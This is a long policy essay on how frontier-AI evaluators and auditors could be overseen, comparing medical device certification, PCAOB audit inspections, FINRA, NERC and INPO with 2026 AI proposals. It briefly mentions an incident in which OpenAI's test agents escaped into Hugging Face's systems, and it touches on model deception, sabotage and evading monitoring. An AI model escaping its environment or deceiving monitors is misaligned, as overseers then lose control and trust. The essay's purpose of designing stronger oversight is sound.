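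The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI developer could easily give an evaluator a model that differs from the one it releases, because it chooses the version and knows when the test will take place. An evaluator could reduce this risk by buying access as an ordinary customer after the release and repeating some of its tests. This wouldn't reveal what a version without safeguards can do, but it would show whether the public gets the safeguards the evaluator tested.

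The failed certification of Boeing's 737 MAX began with a regulator that relied on the manufacturer's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf, because it lacked the staff to review everything itself and those employees knew the aircraft well. The 737 MAX had a new software system, MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

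The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS and that the employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees who responded reported perceiving undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it and forbids companies from interfering with their work. In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

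Delegation is tempting in AI for the same reasons, since developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI are in a better position than Boeing's delegates because OpenAI doesn't employ them. But they still depend on OpenAI to tell them when a model or its safeguards have changed, just as the FAA depended on Boeing for similar information. A regulator that relied on such assessors would need staff who could understand the evidence and ask for more.

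### When there are too few certifiers

Partly because of the PIP scandal, the EU adopted stricter medical device rules in 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, and many devices that had been on sale for years needed new certificates. About 20 bodies had qualified when the rules took effect.

A backlog formed quickly. According to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules by October 2022, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. By January 2023, 36 bodies had qualified and another 26 were waiting for a decision. Hospitals risked losing safe devices because the bodies couldn't review applications in time. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

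The stricter rules may well have improved the notified bodies that qualified, but the deadline allowed too little time to approve them. AI could face the same problem with far fewer organizations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a licensed verifier could take effect when only one exists. That firm might not be able to serve every developer, and it would have little reason to fear losing clients. A safer rule would start the duty only once the licensed verifiers could together handle the expected number of assessments.

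### What AI evaluators can use now

Even without a new law, an AI evaluator can state its uncertainty, keep a full record of each test and let another laboratory repeat some of its work. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), applies to laboratories of any size, so even a small nonprofit could organize its work around it. Koivula and Tlaie want recognized accreditors to approve AI assessors, but accreditation is further off because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, neither the criteria nor the institutions for it exist yet.

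Kalkar and colleagues recommend starting with revocable designations for defined kinds of work. The designating body would not have to be part of the government. It would first check expertise, quality management and conflicts of interest, then also require validated methods as they become available. This approach fits the evidence from laboratories better than a general license to evaluate AI would. An accreditor can judge whether a team runs a particular coding test consistently, even while experts disagree about whether the test predicts real-world harm.

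Proficiency tests are the most promising tool to adopt next, because they check what evaluators actually do and don't require agreement on a unit of danger. The national institutes could organize a first round with an open model, a narrow test and a spread they had fixed in advance. They could invite METR, SecureBio, commercial firms and the developers' own testing teams. Publishing each participant's score would let customers and regulators compare their work directly and see which evaluators had declined to take part.

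## How are financial auditors overseen, and would it work for AI?

The people who oversee financial auditors read the files from finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion. They rely on these files because a company normally pays only one firm to audit its accounts, so auditors can rarely show their competence by comparing results, as laboratories do when they measure the same item. Several plans for auditing AI companies borrow from this system of oversight.

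### What an auditor's opinion claims

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor then gives an opinion on them. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under a named set of accounting rules. An error is material if it could change an investor's decision. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company earning $200 million before tax, they would worry about a $10 million error but not a $50,000 one.

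Auditors test samples of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and question managers' estimates. This gives them "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. At large US public companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to catch errors and fraud in the accounts.

A clean audit opinion doesn't assess whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying. It also can't guarantee that there is no fraud, since managers who work together can forge the evidence an auditor relies on. Many people think it does rule out fraud, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this "expectations gap" has outlasted major reforms. The gap could be wider for AI, where customers might take "audited" to mean "safe".

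### Enron, Andersen and the 2002 reforms

Enron, an energy trading company in Texas, kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in separate entities. Accounting rules at the time allowed this if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3% of an entity's capital. Enron designed entities to meet this minimum, but some fell short. In November 2001, it cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and the next month it filed for bankruptcy.

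Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000, so Andersen risked losing a lot of money by challenging the accounts. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as a federal investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen's clients had left, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl recalls in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

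Before 2002, American audit firms largely policed themselves, partly by reviewing one another's work. In July of that year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their auditing standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Its money comes mainly from a fee on public companies and brokers.

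The Act also dealt with conflicts of interest like Andersen's. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audits, because the auditor would then be checking its own work. It can sell some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. That committee, made up of independent directors, also hires and supervises the auditor, which managers often used to do. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, although the firm can keep the client for decades.

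Inspection is the board's largest activity. According to a PCAOB statement on its 2026 budget, more than 500 inspectors examine between 220 and 230 firms a year. Six firms have enough public clients to require inspection every year, and the others must be inspected at least every three years. The law requires a public report on each inspection, but the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

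An audit firm that knows which files the inspectors will choose can revise them before the inspection. KPMG did this after hiring people from the PCAOB and obtaining confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, a penalty that also covered cheating on training exams. An AI evaluator's secret test questions could leak in the same way, because people move between evaluators and developers.

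### Have inspections made audits better?

The usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor issued its opinion without enough supporting evidence. The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters, Ho (2025) and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

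| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | — |

The 2025 reports, published in August 2026, covered only the six largest firms. The two outside the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

These rates don't describe the average audit, because inspectors mostly choose riskier audits. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade group, makes this point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which counts one restatement of accounts among the 312 audits reviewed in 2025. But even when the accounts were right, an auditor with too little evidence may have been lucky.

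It is hard to tell from the rates alone whether audits got worse until 2023 and then improved, or whether the inspectors changed. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest improvement. Inspectors found deficiencies in 50 of 255 Big Four audits in 2024 and in 20 of 256 in 2025. Kramer puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. He estimates that the 2025 rate would have been about 17% if the decline since 2022 had continued at the same pace.

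EY credits its improvement, from 28% to 5%, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The board had dated all four firms' reports on the same day the year before, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, and it published no staff study to explain the improvement. The dates are weak evidence, but the calculation rules out luck, so either the audits or the inspections changed a great deal.

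Academic studies use measures that don't depend on the inspectors' own grading. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) compared companies already under the new regime with others still waiting for it. They could do this because oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their financial year, their auditor and the schedule of first inspections. Once oversight began, share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news, and trading around annual reports increased. Investors evidently found the accounts more believable, though this doesn't prove that the accounts were more accurate.

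DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, came closer to measuring the audits themselves. They noted that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved US audits. They examined how each audit firm changed as its inspection results varied from year to year. After inspectors criticized more of a firm's internal control audits, the firm gave more clients adverse opinions on their controls, including clients whose accounts were misstated. It also charged higher fees, which suggests that it was doing more work.

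Investors also seem to learn something new from inspection reports. Some small audit firms have so few clients that investors can guess which company an inspector's criticism concerns. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, found that the shares of these firms' clients rose after a clean report and fell after one that listed deficiencies.

I'm fairly persuaded that inspections improved audits, mainly because these studies used different methods and reached compatible results. They don't show that inspections prevent failures as large as Enron's, which are much harder to study because they are rare.

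### Four firms and a weakened regulator

Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest firms to four, which now audit companies with about 80% of the value of the US stock market. If another one closed, thousands of companies would need a new auditor, and many of the remaining firms couldn't take the job because they already sold those companies services that auditors are prohibited from selling to companies they audit. Regulators therefore hesitate to close a large firm. In 2005, the Justice Department let KPMG avoid a criminal trial over illegal tax shelters by paying $456 million and accepting outside monitoring.

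Regulators can impose penalties harsher than a fine without closing a firm. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator barred EY's German firm from taking on new listed clients for two years over its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion in cash that didn't exist. Smaller penalties may not deter anyone, and Scholl points to the $745,000 fine on accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange.

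In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). That gives him detailed knowledge of auditing, but EY is one of the firms the board inspects.

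The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that fiscal discipline and effective regulation "complement each other". In November 2026, the board approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

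Enforcement slowed sharply during the change of leadership. Cornerstone Research counted 28 completed actions over auditing in 2025 before the PCAOB's previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year. The SEC is hiring its own group to investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that the PCAOB reorganized its enforcement staff into five specialized units in November.

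The board also plans to focus its inspections on each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This could uncover causes of deficiencies across hundreds of audits. But inspectors would still need to examine finished audits to know whether the system works. In June, the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

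An AI overseer built on this model would need protection from the government as well as from the companies it inspects. A legal duty to publish inspection results would help. Kramer could notice the sudden drop in deficiencies only because Congress had required the board to publish a report on every inspection.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for auditing AI companies comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, founded it with $7.5 million from donors, including an AI insurance company and employees of AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions helped write its January 2026 paper. They know the practical problems well,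 but some of their employers could gain work if developers had to commission audits.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its practices against relevant standards. They would audit the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer's public model might be well protected while its staff use a more capable internal version with fewer safeguards. A company might also loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves, or protect its public service but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, easy to steal.

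Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column gives the timetable they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Already feasible |
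| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and computing records; any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
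| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records throughout the company; hardware; short-notice inspections by separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but the auditor would still be taking the company's word for much of the information. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Both levels mainly help find mistakes and carelessness.

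The upper levels mainly address deliberate deception. An AAL-3 auditor would track the company's use of computing power closely enough to conclude that it had not secretly carried out a training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The best work they found by the end of 2025 had reached only AAL-1. Their examples include METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count work at this level as an audit.

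SecureBio had much of the technical access that AAL-1 calls for when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't examine how OpenAI made its decisions. The outside assessors OpenAI agreed to admit in November could go further. Apollo's team is due to stay for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2, but to meet that level it would also need to see decision records, repeat OpenAI's tests and check that customers get the model it examined.

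Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Its inspectors could probably review every frontier audit, since few companies would need one. But with so few audits, deficiency rates would be much less informative than they are in accounting. If there were eight audits a year, one deficient audit would raise the rate by 12.5 percentage points. Closing an AI auditor could also be harder than closing one of the Big Four if only two or three firms were qualified to replace it.

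### Did the company follow its plan, and was the plan good enough?

Financial auditors can disagree about an estimate, but they share detailed rules on questions such as when a company may record a sale. AI auditors have no agreed, detailed criteria for deciding whether a frontier system is safe enough, as Brundage and colleagues concede. They also have no rule of thumb, like the 5% one in financial auditing, for deciding which changes to a model are large enough to matter.

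This is less of a problem when the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards on any model that scores above 60% on a biology test. An auditor can look up the score, confirm that the company ran the test properly, and check whether the safeguards were on. A second auditor with the same records should reach the same answer, and an inspector could later tell whether the first auditor had enough evidence.

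Judging whether the framework is adequate is much harder, because the auditor would have to decide whether 60% is the right threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused fewer of SecureBio's high-risk prompts than the best models did. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether OpenAI's other protections made that acceptable. Without a shared standard, an inspector would struggle to show that either auditor was wrong.

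Compliance audits have a serious weakness, however, because developers write the rules they are audited against. Enron, by contrast, had to work around accounting rules that someone else had written. An AI company could raise its threshold from 60% to 80% and pass the next audit without making anything safer, or it could promise only to take "appropriate" measures. Illinois's compulsory audits will face this problem. An auditor could reduce it by reporting every change to the framework since the last audit and listing any promises too vague to test.

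When financial auditors examine internal controls, they judge whether the controls are well designed as well as whether employees follow them. They can do this because everyone agrees that the controls are meant to produce reliable accounts. An AI auditor could similarly judge whether safeguards were good enough to block a required share of attacks, once someone with public authority had set that share. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar role for verifiers, who would check systems against an established framework but would not decide which risks warrant regulation. The FRONTIER Act would leave more of that judgment to its licensed verifiers.

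Supporters of early AI audits can reply that accounting standards also grew out of practice. Congress began requiring audited accounts for new public share offerings in 1933, when companies were still largely free to choose their accounting methods. A committee of accountants started issuing formal guidance in 1939, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the standards today, took over only in 1973. Auditors had to use their judgment throughout those decades, and their disputes showed where rules were needed.

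This is a good argument for starting compliance audits now and publishing how auditors handle the hard cases, but a weaker one for letting auditors certify that a company is safe enough. Accounting rules improved partly because people eventually discover bad accounts, often when a company runs out of cash. Standard-setters tightened the rule that had let Enron hide debts in 2003, little more than a year after its bankruptcy. A poor standard for catastrophic AI risk could appear to work for years until the first disaster. Standard-setters could learn more safely from near-misses, such as the escape of OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face's systems, but only if developers have to disclose them.

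## Could an industry-funded body set and enforce the rules?

AI auditors can't judge whether a company is safe enough until someone writes a standard. Several 2026 proposals would give that job to a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for that industry, usually under a government agency's supervision. Most are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

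### How FINRA works

The law requires almost every US brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees pay for it. Unlike a member of a voluntary association, a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't resign and keep trading.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves the draft and the SEC publishes it for comment. Most rules take effect only if the SEC then approves them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

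FINRA's examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If they find a firm overcharging customers, for example, the firm can settle or contest the case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power unsupervised. An AI body that tried to ban a model on its own authority could face the same objection.

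Critics consider FINRA too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that it believed deserved the label. The consultants relied on public records, so FINRA may have known of reasons to spare some of those firms, but it is hard to see why it would have spared them all.

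### From a federal regulator to a voluntary accord

Mark Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Also in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO".

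Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published his own version on July 14. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes an industry-funded body with a mostly independent board. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models, including foreign and freely downloadable ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory, Kahn reports.

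Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its safety standards, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

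The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed new rules, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

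OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

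The planners haven't decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing center. They have considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser, though they may not have approached her. If she accepted, the head of one evaluator would advise the body that certifies others.

Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord on September 29. Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The accord is not legally binding and names no agency to supervise it (The National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (The Standard, *US administration officials met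 with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place. There is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

By early December, the idea of a federally supervised regulator had led to voluntary promises and a plan for a private body. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August, though he remains DeepMind's chair and says he will spend more time on policy (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)).

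The private body also has an antitrust problem, because competitors that agree to delay their products can break the law even if they do it for safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He is a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the December deadlines.

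Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, has proposed a more traditional system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and independent auditors would check compliance before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

### The case for self-regulation

Supporters argue that an industry body can hire people the government can't. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. He also expects insiders to write rules faster and with more expertise than an agency could.

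Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator higher pay, industry funding and faster procedures. But he observes that it has never done so, though it has repeatedly given those advantages to self-regulatory organizations.

His other argument is that a private nonprofit is better protected from politics, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will but cannot remove a nonprofit's board. This protection depends on how Congress writes the law. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is also a private nonprofit, yet the SEC replaced nearly all its members. Thomas would let only the AI body's own board remove a member, and would require new independent governors to be approved by a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones.

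Thomas would let the body's government supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the response was poor. This is meant to stop the body from writing one adequate set of rules and then relaxing. The history of electricity regulation suggests this power would be important.

### Electricity: an industry votes on binding rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) spent decades writing voluntary rules for keeping the power grid running. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure spread, cutting off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards enforceable, and the first mandatory ones took effect in 2007.

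Industry experts still draft the standards, and power companies, large customers and other groups vote on them. A standard needs two-thirds of a weighted vote, then approval from NERC's independent board and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission can reject a standard or order NERC to address a subject, but it can't write the standard itself. Companies that break the rules can face fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

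The 2005 law gave NERC real authority. In 2019, for example, one power company accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, so customers couldn't learn from the official notice that their supplier had violated the standards.

NERC has been slow to write rules. In February 2011, cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas and neighboring states. NERC and federal staff recommended better preparation for winter, but the industry adopted only voluntary guidance. Ten years later, a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and state officials linked 246 deaths to the storm. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the 2011 outages. In that time, a developer that releases a model every six months would release 24.

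The power companies had plenty of expertise, but many of them would have had to pay for the winter equipment they were voting on. AI developers would face a similar conflict if they voted on a rule that delayed their own releases. Thomas's proposal would help because the supervisor he proposes could write the missing rule, which the energy commission can't do.

### Nuclear power: operators inspect one another

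US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO has no legal power to punish anyone. About every two years, it inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

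INPO keeps these ratings from the public, but at an annual meeting it shows every chief executive how the others' plants performed. A low rating can also cost money. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

Nuclear companies accept this scrutiny partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO's early years, called them "hostages of each other". His account of Peach Bottom, a poorly run plant in Pennsylvania, also shows the limits of peer pressure, because INPO's criticism carried far more weight once the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had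 been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

The industry's unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but it is hard to say how much, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, some weak plants closed, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep reactors running.

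Inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government had caught it in time.

AI companies have shown some interest in inspecting one another. Elon Musk proposed in September that rival developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a limited version on their public models in 2025. But AI developers compete for the same customers and could learn valuable secrets from a rival's unreleased model, whereas nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that can shut down a company for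 ignoring its peers.

| Body | Must companies take part? | Government's role | What can happen to a poor performer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, if they are brokers dealing with the public | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Fine, suspension or expulsion |
| NERC | Yes, if they run or use the main power grid | Energy commission approves standards and reviews penalties | Fine |
| INPO | Not by law, but their insurer requires it | None directly; a separate regulator can close plants | Pressure from other executives; higher premiums |
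| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | None planned | Undecided |

NERC's voluntary rules failed in 2003, whereas a regulator backed INPO and an insurer made INPO membership a condition of coverage. The planned AI authority has neither a law nor an insurer to back it. It could still do useful work on reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but it seems unlikely to stop a member from releasing a profitable model.

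### Separating the rules from the testing

FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes violations. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that a single industry-funded body shouldn't have so many roles in AI. They doubt that giving public governors a majority on the board is enough protection, because those governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

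They also point out that FINRA has never had to keep military secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive. Governments in Europe and Asia might not trust an American body funded by AI companies.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts, each with its own organization and funding. The first is writing specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies could not fund it. The second is building shared testing tools, which the companies would fund, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. The third is carrying out the evaluations, a job for institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as RAND working with a civil rights group.

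For a biology test, the specification would state how much help a model may give an untrained person before the model needs extra safeguards. The shared tools would include software such as METR's Hawk. A team like SecureBio's would then run the test and report the result. OpenAI could pay for the software but would have no financial influence over the people who set the limit.

This is a better division than FINRA's for a field with so few settled rules, since whoever decides what counts as dangerous has more influence than whoever runs the test. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the neutral funding. Thomas's proposed levy on companies that sell computing power wouldn't meet their condition, because some of the largest sellers, including Google, also develop AI. The groups would also need to work closely together, or the first might write specifications that the third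 couldn't test.

### How standards committees reach agreement

Established standards bodies already separate writing a standard from checking compliance with it. ISO, which publishes the laboratory standards that accreditors use, has one member organization per country. These members send experts to its committees, many of whom work for companies in the industry concerned. ISO develops AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

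A group of experts writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and all the national members vote on it. To pass, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. The committee must also try to resolve objections, since ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group. The process usually takes about three years.

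Other bodies accept less agreement in exchange for speed. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes how small groups of companies began writing their own technical standards around the 1980s. These groups worked faster because they left out most other people with an interest in the result. The three companies' planned authority follows this pattern.

The broader approach can be slow, as it has been in Europe. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to spell out many of its requirements for high-risk systems, and a company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed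 up the main standards, with a new target of late 2026. Even on that schedule, the standards would be about a year and a half late, and they don't cover frontier models.

The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC had the difficult job of turning legal ideas such as fairness into requirements that a company could check. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated that more than half of the committee's members in early 2025 came from companies or consultancies. Small charities can rarely spare someone for years of meetings, so industry experts can end up in the majority even when the process is open to everyone.

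### When a test is called a standard

In most industries, experts agree on a standard and then design tests to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this order is reversed in AI. Companies and researchers publish a test, often without consulting anyone outside their field, and policymakers then treat a good score as though the model had met an agreed standard. Abdu and Jacobs call this the "standards metaphor".

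The word "standard" suggests a document that many people with different interests have argued over and accepted. AI benchmarks usually don't go through that process. For example, Abdu and Jacobs cite a Hugging Face leaderboard where users can tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Someone had to define those terms before models could be scored on them, but users can't see that decision in the ranking. Developers can also choose the tests that make their models look good, because nobody has agreed on which tests matter.

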